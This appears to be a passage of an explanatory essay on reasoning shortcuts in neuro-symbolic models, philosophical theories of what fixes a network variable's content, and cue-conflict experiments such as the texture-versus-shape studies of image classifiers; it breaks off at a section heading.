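In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) provide a program that counts the mappings that fit the training data in larger tasks. They tried it on formulas with three yes-or-no concepts. With a complete training set, 6 mappings fitted "all three are true" and 24 fitted "an odd number are true". With a single training example, 192 mappings fitted the odd-number task. For the all-true task, 48 fitted if the example was positive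 and 336 if it was negative, because one combination of concepts makes the label positive and seven make it negative.

Symmetries in the rules explain many of the surviving mappings. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes two sources of symmetry. If the rules fall into groups that share no concepts, concepts can be swapped within each group independently. Arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, permits rotations. For example, a rule about the difference between two clock times still holds if the network reads every clock as one hour ahead.

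A network may also divide its probability among several mappings. In DeepProbLog, any weighted mixture of mappings that fit the labels also fits them, so if two mappings fit, infinitely many mixtures do too. This suggests that when the ambiguity can't be removed, the network's probabilities should at least reflect it. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) takes this view and recommends equal probabilities for all members of a "confusion set", the concept combinations that the data don't distinguish.

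Many networks cannot represent this uncertainty because they treat the concepts as independent. Suppose the label says whether two binary digits differ, and the input digits are 1 and 0. Reading every 1 as 0 and every 0 as 1 would also fit the training data, so the extractor should give half its probability to (1,0) and half to (0,1). But if it treats the digits as independent and gives each a fifty-fifty probability, it also puts a quarter each on (1,1) and (0,0), which predict the wrong label. Training penalises this, so the network moves to one of the two readings and becomes confident in it, with no evidence for preferring it. High confidence in a concept is therefore poor evidence that its name is right.

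### What each remedy adds

Each term of the formula gives a way to lower the count: stricter rules, more combinations in the data, an additional training goal, or limits on what the extractor can learn. We can compare these exactly in the digit example. Every comparison in the table starts from the original two pairs, with images read separately.

| Added to the two pairs | Mappings that still fit |
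|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| Different digits must get different readings | 36 |
| A second label: is the first digit larger? | 15 |
| Concept labels for pictures of 4 | 6 |
| A second label: the product | 4 |
| Both second labels | 1 |

The requirement that different digits get different readings represents reconstruction, in which a second network must redraw the input from the concepts. If the extractor read both 2s and 5s as 4, the second network would receive the same reading for both and couldn't redraw each correctly. Reconstruction needs no extra labels, but it assumes the concepts correspond to visible differences that can be redrawn, which is reasonable for digits but much less so for street scenes. It also doesn't prevent swaps, because a network that exchanges pedestrians and red lights keeps all the information needed to redraw them.

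Adding a second label is a form of multi-task learning, where the network has to solve several problems with the same concepts. Someone must collect the labels for the additional problems, and some problems help more than others. For these two pairs, the sum and the product together leave four possible mappings, although Marconato and colleagues state that they leave only the intended one. Reading 4s as 5s and 5s as 4s still gives a sum of 9 and a product of 20, and swapping 2 and 3 also leaves both results unchanged. Adding a label for which digit is larger rules out the three unintended mappings.

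Suppose we add the ambulance's rule to the driving example as a second task, so the training data include emergencies in which the vehicle must still stop for pedestrians but may pass red lights. Of the 27 mappings, 4 remain, and all of them identify pedestrians correctly. They differ only in whether they indicate a red light when there is also a pedestrian, a case in which the light never affects the decision.

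Concept supervision, which means training on annotated concepts, is the most direct remedy. Annotating the 4s in the digit example also fixes the 5s, and annotating the 3s as well fixes the rest. So few annotations are enough because, again, the network reads each image separately. A flexible extractor that looks at the whole scene could learn the annotated combinations correctly and still misread the others. In the worst case, people would have to annotate every combination, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts. A variant that needs fewer annotations gives the network a few annotated examples of each concept and classifies new inputs by their similarity to these prototypes. It works as well as full annotation under the substantial assumption that the inputs for each concept form separate clusters inside the network.

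Designers can also edit the rules. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding a rule that a red and a green light cannot both be on. This rules out the swap because, given a picture of a pedestrian at a green light, the swapped network would report both lights as on. But a network whose "pedestrian" variable responds to both pedestrians and red lights, and whose "red light" variable never responds, satisfies the new rule and still stops correctly every time. Designers cannot edit the rule for addition without making it a different operation.

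Some less demanding methods are not guaranteed to reduce the number of possible referents. One rewards the network for using all the concept values about equally often, and another trains it to assign the same concepts to slightly altered copies of an image. These methods mainly make the network less likely to merge concepts.

Newer proposals confirm that a remedy has to supply the specific missing information. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) gives the network background knowledge about its concepts and finds improvements only where that knowledge resolves an ambiguity left by the labels. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) instead change how the rules connect to the network by encoding all the rules and constraints in a single matrix.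 They conclude that such design choices are critical to reducing shortcuts. A better connection can steer training towards one solution, but the number of solutions that fit stays the same if the labels, rules and learnable mappings do not change.

### How often the concepts come out wrong

Bortolotti and colleagues trained five kinds of model on three tasks known to permit shortcuts. In the first, the network adds two digits, but the training pairs are always both even or both odd, so no sum links the even digits to the odd ones. In the second, it decides whether two pictures of coloured shapes follow the same pattern. The third is a version of the driving task with computer-generated street scenes. The table gives the average F1 score over ten training runs, first for the labels and then for the concepts. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share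 of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Digit sums | Shapes | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.87 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.77 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.46 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.89 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.61 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.57 / 0.07 | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.44 |
| Network using CLIP | 0.62 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.90 / 0.43 |

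DeepProbLog's result on the digit sums is the clearest case. Its answers were nearly always right, but it almost always misread the individual digits and used only about half of the ten digits. Logic Tensor Networks, which apply the rules through a logic where statements can be partly true, read the digits about as poorly and gave less accurate answers.

Only the concept bottleneck model received concept labels. For the digits, it received 100 labeled examples, all of them 3, 4, 8 or 9. Its concept scores are the highest on all three tasks, but it also learns its own final layer instead of using fixed rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

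The last two rows need more caution. CLIP, a model trained on many captioned images, supplied the representation of each image here. Neither network has named concepts, so Bortolotti and colleagues had to extract them afterwards with a method similar to a probe, which they note adds noise. Some of the low scores may therefore come from the extraction rather than the network.

Wrong concepts hurt performance when the rules changed. Under the ambulance rules for the driving task, DeepProbLog's label score fell from 0.80 to 0.62, and Logic Tensor Networks' score fell from 0.82 to 0.72.

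These figures show that ordinary training often ends in a wrong mapping when one is available, but they don't measure how common shortcuts are in practice, because the tasks were chosen for their ambiguity. The 2026 review lists ten remedies. Researchers had tried four of them, including concept supervision and prototypes, on the real driving pictures in BDD-OIA, and none removed every shortcut.

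### Networks whose concepts nobody named

Most of the networks that interpretability researchers study have no list of concepts or written rules. Bortolotti and colleagues say that reasoning shortcuts are "not well-defined" for these networks. A mapping counts as a shortcut only by comparison with an intended mapping, and nobody chose what a given neuron in these networks should represent.

In an intermediate case, a network has a layer set aside for concepts but learns its rules from data. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, extend the theory to this case, where the concepts and the rules can both be wrong in ways that cancel out. Suppose the task is to say whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even. A network could represent even digits as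 0 and odd digits as 1, then subtract the second from the first. This gives the correct answers for the training pairs, 0, 0 and 1, but gives −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one, which the network has never seen. Such joint shortcuts can far outnumber the ordinary ones. Even combining several remedies often failed to meet the conditions that would guarantee the right concepts and rules.

When a network learns its rules and nobody has assigned names to its variables beforehand, swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" is not a mistake. The network has one variable for each, and a researcher can name them correctly by looking at the pictures that activate them. Merging two concepts is still a problem. Of the 60 mappings in the digit example, 36 keep the four digits distinct and would be harmless after renaming. The other 24 give at least two digits the same reading, and relabeling cannot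 recover the difference from that reading alone.

A neuro-symbolic network has to pass everything through its named concepts, so if those merge pedestrians with red lights, its rules can't distinguish the two. But an ordinary network might detect them separately in an early layer and combine them later into something like "reason to stop". A researcher who found only the later variable would be wrong to conclude that the network can't tell them apart.

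The basic argument about likelihood does carry over. When two ways of arranging a network's internal variables produce the same outputs on all the training data, the loss on those data cannot favour either. Whatever decides between them must come from elsewhere, such as the architecture, the starting weights or the ease of learning one property before another, as with the networks that represented colour more strongly than shape. The freedom is also greater than in the neuro-symbolic case, because the later layers can adapt to whatever the earlier ones provide. (Whether a single finished network also admits several mechanistic explanations is a separate question.)

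Large models trained on varied data may be less prone to this problem. Marconato and colleagues expect such training to act partly like multi-task learning and concept supervision, since matching a vast number of images with captions should force a model to keep colour and shape apart. This is a conjecture, and they cite findings that models of this kind still misidentify some basic visual concepts. It is also an open question whether the theory applies to these models at all. If the conjecture is right, a language model should be unlikely to confuse pedestrians with red lights, because its training data contains many sentences about pedestrians that would make no sense about red lights, and confusing the two would lead to many wrong predictions. It would be more likely to confuse two properties that nearly always call for the same next word, since this would cause few errors.

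## Theories of what fixes a representation's content

Two names for a variable can both fit every picture in a data set. If only one is right, some fact beyond the pictures must make it right, and a theory of content explains what that fact is. Philosophers developed most of these theories for words, animals and people, and some now apply them to neural networks. The choice of theory matters because it determines what counts as a mistake, for example whether the black-cat network is wrong when a black dog turns its output on.

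### Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts

The best-known argument that nothing makes one candidate correct comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist studying an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is in view, so are undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on its head, and a momentary slice of the rabbit's life. Anyone who points at one of these also points at the others, so pointing can't show which one "gavagai" refers to.

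The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" would favour whole rabbits only if she has translated the local word for "same" correctly. If the word means "belongs to the same rabbit as", a "yes" fits rabbit parts just as well. Because she can offset a change in the translation of one word with a change in another, Quine concluded that there is no fact about which complete translation is correct.

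Robert Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, explains why this argument is harder to dismiss than more extreme ones. Some philosophers have argued that "London" could refer to any object. A theory that requires a causal connection between a word and its referent rules that out, but it doesn't rule out undetached rabbit parts, because anything causally connected to a rabbit is normally connected to its parts and slices too.

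The main replies look at how words combine. In 1975 the philosopher Gareth Evans asked what "white" would apply to if "rabbit" applied to undetached rabbit parts:

- If "white" applies to white things, a brown rabbit with a white foot satisfies "white rabbit", because its foot is both white and a rabbit part.
- If "white" applies to the parts of white rabbits, "white rabbit" comes out right but "white house" does not.
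- If "white" applies to the parts of any white thing, houses come out right. But the white foot is part of something white, so the brown rabbit again satisfies "white rabbit".

Jerry Fodor added a case with two nouns. A rabbit's ear is an undetached part of both a rabbit and an ear, so on the strange interpretation it would be true that something is both a rabbit and an ear.

These objections succeed against a reinterpretation that changes one noun's referent and leaves the rest of the language alone. They don't show that a more thorough reinterpretation must fail, as Evans conceded. Robert Williams tries to put Quine's case in its strongest form by writing out complete rival interpretations for a fragment of English that includes tense. Evans also objected, more basically, that Quine ignored simplicity. He thought that a noun should apply to things whose boundaries the speakers are sensitive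 to, and people who talk about rabbits pay attention to where one rabbit ends and the next begins.

Evans's test can't be applied to the black-cat network, because the network has no other concepts, such as "same", "white" or "ear", for its output to combine with. Armstrong proposes probing a language model for "part" and "undetached" because it has many related concepts.

### The disjunction problem and the frog

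Fodor's disjunction problem is about error. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate it with a brain state that is usually caused by dogs but can also be caused by a horse in poor light. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "dog or horse in poor light", and the horse fits that description. The same would be true of anything else that caused the state, so it could never be mistaken. A causal theory must also explain why the state represents the dog rather than the light the dog reflects or the image on the retina, which are also among its causes.

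Philosophers usually illustrate the problem with the example of a frog, which flicks out its tongue at passing flies and at other small dark moving things, such as air-gun pellets. The state in its visual system that triggers the tongue could stand for "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". In a pond, these candidates almost always coincide. In a laboratory, a pellet is a conflict case, and whether the frog makes a mistake by flicking its tongue at it depends on which candidate is the state's content.

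*How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (Cojocariu, 2026) uses the example of a frog to show why a history of selection looks like a promising account of what fixes a representation's content. A frog whose detector responds to shadows and pellets goes hungry, and over many generations the frogs that reliably caught flies left more offspring. Errors therefore harm the frog regardless of how anyone interprets its detector.

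### Causes and information

The simplest informational theory is that a state represents what it carries information about. In the original training set, the network's output carries as much information about species as about colour, so this theory doesn't determine which of the two the output represents.

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske tried to account for error by separating a learning period from what comes later. On his account, a state represents what it carried information about during learning, and it is mistaken if it later occurs when that thing is absent. The network's learning period is its training, when every animal that turned the output on was both black and a cat.

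The question of what would have happened if a white cat had turned up during the learning period has two answers, depending on whether we hold the weights fixed. If somebody had merely shown a picture of a white cat to the trained network, the output would probably have stayed off, which suggests that it represents "black". If somebody had added many such pictures to the training set with the label "cat", training would have changed the weights until the output came on for them, which suggests that it represents "cat".

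Fodor proposed a different solution, called asymmetric dependence, in which a state's content is the cause on which its other causes depend. Horses in poor light trigger the dog state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped triggering it, horses would too, but if horses stopped, dogs would still trigger it.

Applied to the network, this rule favours "black", so the output is correct when a black dog turns it on. Black dogs turn the output on far more often than white cats do, so cats mostly turn it on by being black. If the network stopped being sensitive to colour, it would also lose most of its response to cats, but if it stopped being sensitive to species, it would keep most of its response to black animals.

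However, the same reasoning seems to imply that the output represents dark pixels, since black animals turn it on only by producing them. Fodor replied to this kind of worry that dogs don't affect a person's senses through a fixed list of patterns, because they can look, sound and smell different on every occasion. This is plausible for a person's concept of a dog, but the list may be quite short for a small image classifier responding to black.

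### Selection history

Teleosemantics holds that a representation's content depends on its function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept animals with hearts alive. A diseased heart still has this function, though it performs it badly. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed theories that treat representations in the same way. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the example of neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Evolution selected these neurons because their activity carried information about edges, so a neuron that fires when there is no edge misrepresents what is there.

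For the frog, Millikan and Neander reach different contents from the same history. Millikan looks at the systems that use the signal, such as the tongue and the stomach, and asks what had to be true for them to do their job in the way that explains their survival. The frog had to be snapping at food, so the content is "food", and a frog that snaps at a pellet is mistaken. Neander looks at what the detector has the function of responding to. Evolution favoured the response because flies were nutritious, but the frog's eyes respond to size, darkness and movement. On her view, the content is close to "small dark moving thing", so the frog detects the pellet correctly. A mistake would be something like a damaged frog snapping at a large, slow object.

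Fodor objected that natural selection can't determine which of these candidates is the representation's content. If the flies in the pond were always the only small dark moving things there, the same frogs survived whether we describe them as catching flies or as catching small dark moving things.

In the network's case, we can prove that the two histories are identical. Training repeats an update of the form

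w_new = w − η Σᵢ ∇L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

where w is the list of weights, f(xᵢ; w) is the output for picture xᵢ, yᵢ is the label, L measures the error, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the weights, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose one engineer labels the pictures by species and another labels the same pictures by colour. Every cat is black and every dog is white, so each yᵢ is the same for both engineers. If they start from the same weights and show the pictures in the same order, every update is the same. They finish with identical networks, and no step of the calculation rewarded one candidate more than the other.

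A defender of teleosemantics can answer with a distinction from the philosopher Elliott Sober. In his example, a toy sorts balls by letting the smallest ones fall through its holes, and all of the smallest balls are green. There is selection *of* green balls, but only selection *for* smallness, because size determines which balls fall through. Similarly, we can ask which property caused training to produce the variable.

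Both properties mattered in training, so the ambiguity in the frog example returns. If the engineer labelled the animals by species, the reward depended on whether each animal was a cat. But if the network mostly uses colour, its output was high because the animal was black. A theory like Millikan's, which ties content to what success depended on, favours "cat", while one like Neander's, which ties it to what the detector responds to, favours "black".

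It would also be odd to count the labelling as part of the history, because one engineer's network would then contain a cat detector and the other's a colour detector, even though their weights are identical. A researcher who had only the weights couldn't tell which one she was studying. Landau and Keren discuss a more extreme case, Donald Davidson's "Swampman", an exact copy of a human being produced by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. On classical teleosemantics, the copy's internal states represent nothing, because they have no history of selection.

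Selection history settles some cases that the labels left open. Once a driving network has learned to swap its "pedestrian" and "red light" variables, training keeps the variable labelled "pedestrian" because it carries information about red lights. Its content is therefore "red light", whatever the designers called it. But selection history cannot distinguish between two candidate contents that coincide throughout training, as "cat" and "black" do.

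### Explaining success at a task

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) defines a system's task functions as outcomes that it produces robustly, across a range of conditions, and that evolution, learning or design has stabilised. An internal state represents the condition whose correlation with that state most directly explains how the system produces those outcomes. As Landau and Keren note, Shea relaxes the requirement of an evolutionary past. On his account, Swampman has no settled contents at first but can acquire them by learning from feedback.

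Suppose the network's task is to sort cats from dogs. The output represents "cat" because its correlation with species explains the network's success directly, while its correlation with colour explains that success only when combined with the fact that the cats are black. A variable in an earlier layer of the same network could still represent "black" if later layers combine it with a variable for pointed ears and the explanation of their success mentions both properties.

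This answer assumed that the task was to sort cats, but the network also sorts by colour, and training stabilised both. Robustness may help to choose between them, because sorting by colour is much more robust. If all four kinds of animal are equally common, the output is right about colour 90 per cent of the time and about species 60 per cent, while guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Design, however, supports "cat", because somebody set out to build an animal classifier.

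A network's function could also depend on what people use it for now. This view suits a researcher who wants to explain how a network does its present job, even if it was trained for a different one. But the content of its representations would then change whenever people used the network for something else. For example, an animal shelter could use it to find cats, and a photographer could use the same network to find dark pictures.

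### The best interpretation and natural properties

Interpretationists such as Davidson and David Lewis hold that a state's content is whatever the best interpretation of the whole system assigns to it, and deny that content depends on a special link between each state and its referent. A good interpretation is charitable, meaning that it makes the system mostly right and its behaviour mostly sensible.

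On the training pictures, the output is correct every time whether it means "black" or "cat". Across the four equally common kinds of animal, it is correct 90 per cent of the time if it means "black" and 60 per cent if it means "cat", so "black" is the better reading under charity. But "whatever turns the output on" makes it correct every time, so charity by itself again gives a content that can never be wrong. Hilary Putnam showed in 1981 how far such reinterpretation can go. He assigned new referents to the words in "a cat is on a mat" so that the sentence was about cherries and trees, yet stayed true in exactly the same circumstances.

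Lewis replied that some properties are more natural than others, in that the things sharing them really resemble each other. When two interpretations fit the behaviour about equally well, the one with the more natural properties is correct. This rules out both "whatever turns the output on" and contrived candidates such as "black before 2030 and white afterwards". Armstrong's demand that an external variable have a simple definition of its own has a similar effect, though he offers it as a rule for investigators and not as a theory of what makes content correct.

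Naturalness doesn't clearly favour "black" or "cat". Lewis suggested ranking properties by how long their definitions would be in terms of fundamental physics. A definition of "black" by reflected light would be fairly short, while a definition of "cat" would be enormously long. But cats resemble one another in far more ways than black things such as crows, coal and tyres do. It is also unclear how much naturalness an interpreter should trade for accuracy.

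What seems simple to people may also not be simple for a network. In AlexNet, colour was easier to decode than shape even when both predicted the label perfectly. In a 2026 summary of the final version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that the contents of language models are partly or wholly "alien". A model might track real features of the world that help it to predict but that match no human concept. If so, preferring properties that people find natural would give the model's variables the wrong names.

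### Content that is only partly settled

Some philosophers doubt that the frog's detector must represent exactly one of the candidates. On their view, content is only as specific as the facts that fix it. Baker and colleagues describe a visual neuron that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. The neuron could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, or an element of a texture. If carrying information is all that representation requires, it plausibly represents all three.

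Daniel Dennett defended the indeterminacy of content with the example of a vending machine. The machine is built to accept American quarters but is moved to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. Accepting the local coin looks like an error at first, but once the machine's new owners rely on it to accept that coin, accepting an American quarter is the error. Nothing inside the machine has changed, and Dennett thought there was no deeper fact about what its "accept" state had meant.

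For the black-cat network, this view gives a range of contents, because training leaves open "black", "cat" and "black cat" but excludes "dog" and "white". Further facts about what the network does can narrow the range. For instance, its response to the four kinds of animal depends heavily on colour and slightly on species.

The objection that a state without a definite content can't be wrong is only partly true. If "black" and "cat" both remain candidates, there is no answer to whether the output is wrong when a black dog activates it. But if a white dog activates it, the output is wrong on every remaining candidate. Calling the content indeterminate seems the most defensible description when we know only the network's training data, because those data don't support choosing one candidate over the others.

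### The debate about AI systems

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, were among the first to apply this literature to neural networks at length. Their fictional system, SmartCredit, gives a loan applicant called Lucie a score of 550. Her bank could show her all of the network's calculations, but she still wouldn't know what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness. To explain this, Cappelen and Dever defend externalism, the view that content depends on a system's relations to its surroundings and its past. They also think that existing externalist theories are modelled too closely on human beings, and that a theory suited to AI has to keep the general idea of externalism and drop the details that apply only to people.

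*Making AI Intelligible* adapts Saul Kripke's theory of names to explain what SmartCredit's "high risk" output refers to. In Kripke's theory, an initial use anchors a word to its referent, and later speakers pass the connection on. To explain how a system applies a predicate to something, the book uses functions of the kind found in teleosemantics. It suggests choosing among theories by asking how much knowledge each would give the system's interpreters.

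SmartCredit also shows how a training history can favour the wrong candidate content. Its designers trained it on millions of old cases scored by human assessors. If the assessors were good at their jobs, "likely to repay" and "what an assessor would have scored highly" apply to nearly the same applicants. Where the assessors were systematically wrong about some group, training rewarded the network for agreeing with them. A theory that strictly follows the reward would then assign the content "what an assessor would have scored highly", even though the bank wants "likely to repay".

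Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the vectors in a language model can be about anything outside language. They separate referential grounding, the connection between a representation and a thing in the world, from four other relations that people also call grounding. Most of those connect a representation only to other representations, such as words, sensory images or database entries. In their view, a referentially grounded representation must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long causal chain, and some process must have selected it because carrying that information helped.

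They argue that language models can meet both. People write text in response to the world, so text carries information about it. After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further to give helpful and factually accurate answers. Whether an answer is accurate depends on the world, so this training can select internal states because they track the world. More tentatively, they argue that prediction alone may be enough in restricted domains. Models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game have developed internal states that encode the board position and affect their outputs.

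Even if this is right, it shows only that a state has some referent outside language. In the board game, the list of moves so far fixes the position, so "this square is occupied" coincides with a complicated property of the move list in every legal game. Success at prediction therefore can't show which of the two the state represents. Training for accuracy raises the SmartCredit problem. Human raters reward answers they judge accurate, so wherever they make mistakes, training favours "what a rater would accept" over "true".

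Cojocariu draws a stronger conclusion from the role of human raters. A frog's survival depends on catching flies, whereas developers select a language model for producing suitable language. He holds that the model is connected to the world only through people, and that teleosemantics loses its explanatory force in this setting. Coelho Mollo and Millière reasonably answer that people also rely on indirect connections for much of what they know, as most of us do when we learn about quarks from books. They concede that a language model differs substantially from animals because it depends completely on such connections. Neither argument would settle which of two coinciding properties a state represents.

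They also deny that images or a robot body would be enough for grounding. A model that receives pixels still needs a suitable learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels. This makes the arrangement of dark pixels that black cats produce a third candidate for what the black-cat network represents, alongside "cat" and "black".

Other philosophers start from how words refer. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, describes two such proposals. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's training text comes with a history of people using words to refer to things. Koch (2025) argues that a model can inherit the reference of names through chains of use, much as a student can refer to Napoleon without having met him. Rhee accepts the basic idea but objects that a chain of use doesn't explain what happens inside the model. He proposes that reference involves a whole profile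 of distinctions, inferences and corrections, which training spreads across the model's numerical states.

His objection matters for naming internal variables. A vision-language model could print the word "cat" because an internal variable responded to black fur. By the inheritance argument, the word would still refer to cats, but the variable could represent "black". What a model's words refer to therefore does not show what its activations represent.

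Some researchers have found that large models organise their inputs in increasingly similar ways, and proposed that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Their measure compares the similarity that each model assigns to every pair of inputs. Landau and Keren argue that such a measure can't solve the disjunction problem. In the black-cat example, a pure cat variable and a pure colour variable would assign the same similarity to every pair of training pictures, even though they represent different things. Landau and Keren also cite a 2026 reanalysis by Gröger and colleagues, who corrected for chance matches, which become more common as models grow, and found that many of the reported similarities disappeared.

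### The evidence that each theory calls for

Each theory gives an investigator a different reason to run an experiment, and sometimes a different experiment to run.

| What fixes content | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Information carried | Responses to a stated mix of inputs that includes conflict cases |
| Asymmetric dependence | Removing the response to one candidate and checking whether the response to the other survives |
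| Selection for what success required | Training data, labelling rules, and what later layers do with the variable |
| Selection for a response | Retraining from the same starting weights with one property hidden |
| Task function | Tracing how the variable contributes to success and failure at a stated task |
| Best interpretation, with natural properties | Behaviour over a wide range of situations, and a measure of each candidate's simplicity |
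| Facts that may leave content partly open | A search for further conflict cases, with a list of the candidates that remain |

Anyone with the data and enough computing power can retrain a network, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of the frog. An engineer could convert the black-cat pictures to line drawings, which remove colour, and train again from the same starting weights. If the new network learned slowly or badly, that would be evidence that colour had driven the original training. The evidence would be indirect, because a network trained without colour may learn to use shape even if the original never did.

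Williams and colleagues report Harding's argument about one way of changing a trained network, which is to repeatedly delete the directions from which a probe can read a property. She argues that this doesn't distinguish the content under test from a confounding one. For example, if the probe's directions mixed "cat" with "black", deleting "cat" would also delete "black". Causal abstraction, a more structured approach, compares the effects of changes inside the network with the effects of changes in a simpler model of how the network is supposed to work.

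Even perfect experiments wouldn't make all of the theories agree. Suppose that white cats never turn the output on and black dogs always do. Someone who follows an informational theory will conclude that the output represents "black" and is right about all of these animals. Someone who looks at what the engineer's labels rewarded can conclude that it represents "cat" and is wrong about all of them. Their only disagreement is about the standard for judging the output, since they agree on what the network would do with any animal.

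## Testing the network where the candidates come apart

A researcher will want to know how the black-cat network responds to pictures of white cats, whichever theory of content she accepts. The training set included none, so she has to supply them herself.

### Working out what each candidate predicts

The researcher first lists the candidates and what each predicts for the conflict cases. "Cat" and "black" are the obvious ones, but two combinations of them fit the training pictures just as well.

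| Candidate | Black cat | White dog | White cat | Black dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | on | off | on | off |
| Black | on | off | off | on |
| Both black and a cat | on | off | off | off |
| Black, or a cat, or both | on | off | on | on |

If she tested only white cats and found that the output was off, she might settle on "black", even though "both black and a cat" predicts the same result. She also needs to test black dogs to distinguish the two.

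In the example used earlier, the output was on for 20 per cent of the white cats and 80 per cent of the black dogs, which matches none of the rows. It does match a mixture:

share of pictures that turn the output on = 0.8 × black + 0.2 × cat

Each property counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent. On the training pictures, any two weights that add up to 1 fit equally well, because black cats have both properties and white dogs have neither. The weights can be determined only from the conflict cases, where only one property is present.

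Two different networks could produce these rates. One adds up the evidence from colour and species in every picture, while the other classifies most pictures by colour alone and the rest by species alone. Their on-or-off answers look the same, but the scores they compute just before answering differ. The first network gives white cats and black dogs middling scores, while the second scores most of them as high as black cats or as low as white dogs. This makes it worth recording the internal variable as well as the behaviour.

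For quantities that vary continuously, the weight a model gives each source can be calculated from its answers. Suppose a picture shows a value of 0.60, an accompanying text suggests 0.50, and a model answers 0.53. The picture's weight is then 0.03/0.10 = 0.3. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) applies this method, which comes from research on human perception, to models that take both images and text. The average weight on the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.49 across models. An ideal observer with the same error rates would have given it 0.15 to 0.54. The two sources differed by only 0.05 or 0.10, which keeps the inputs fairly ordinary, but in 39 per cent of the trials the picture still contradicted the range stated in the text.

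### Elephant skin on a cat

In ordinary photographs, animals shaped like elephants have elephant skin, so a classifier could recognise elephants by shape or by texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the two in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They chose 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures that all four of their networks classified correctly, from 16 categories such as cat, elephant and clock. They then used style transfer to repaint the objects with the textures, producing 1,280 conflict cases, including a cat with elephant skin.

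Silhouettes and line drawings would have been simpler, and the networks did much worse on them than people did. But the networks had trained on photographs, so they might have failed because drawings were unfamiliar. The repainted pictures are closer to natural images.

People chose the shape's category in 95.9 per cent of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. The networks' figures ranged from 17.2 per cent for VGG-16 to 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, with 22 per cent for ResNet-50, a widely used design. Geirhos and colleagues then trained a new ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. It chose the shape in 81 per cent of such answers. The same design could evidently learn to use either property, depending on its training data.

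*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) questions how much the original percentages show. Kim and colleagues found that many of the pictures are hard to recognise. When networks trained on the same photographs could choose from their full set of labels, they gave the shape's label for 4 per cent of the pictures, the texture's for 21 per cent, and neither for the rest. The original score leaves out answers that match neither, so a network that gets 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures right scores the same as one that gets 80 and 20 per cent. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting the shape and texture figures separately, and they built a new set of 6,000 pictures that isolate a shape or a texture clearly enough for people and networks to recognise.

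Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the borrowed texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave it an advantage. It also carried colours and pieces of outline, so texture wasn't the only candidate explanation when a network chose the texture's category. They instead weakened one property at a time and measured how much of its accuracy each network kept. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into squares and shuffled them, using large squares for overall shape and small ones for local shape.

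| Property weakened | People | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% | 94.9% |
| Overall shape | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% | 95.9% |
| Local shape | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% | 75.8% |
| Colour | 99.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and that the original experiment may have mistaken this for a texture bias. Local shape is a plausible candidate that the original choice between two options left out. But the rows aren't directly comparable, because Burgert and colleagues found that the filter left about half of the texture in place, while shuffling small squares left less than a fifth of the shape. The test also measures something slightly different from the original experiment, since a network that can use either of two properties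 will lose little when one is removed, even if it would follow that property when the two conflict.

Newer models still show the original pattern in some tests. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) made new conflicting pictures and found that standard image networks mostly followed texture, while networks trained with help from language shifted towards shape. For models that can read, the printed word is another candidate. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) showed seven models a line drawing of a cat with "DOG" written over it and asked them to name the animal. Six answered "dog" in all 50 trials. The test used only one sparse drawing, and a photograph might have changed the result.

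### The coin at the end of the level

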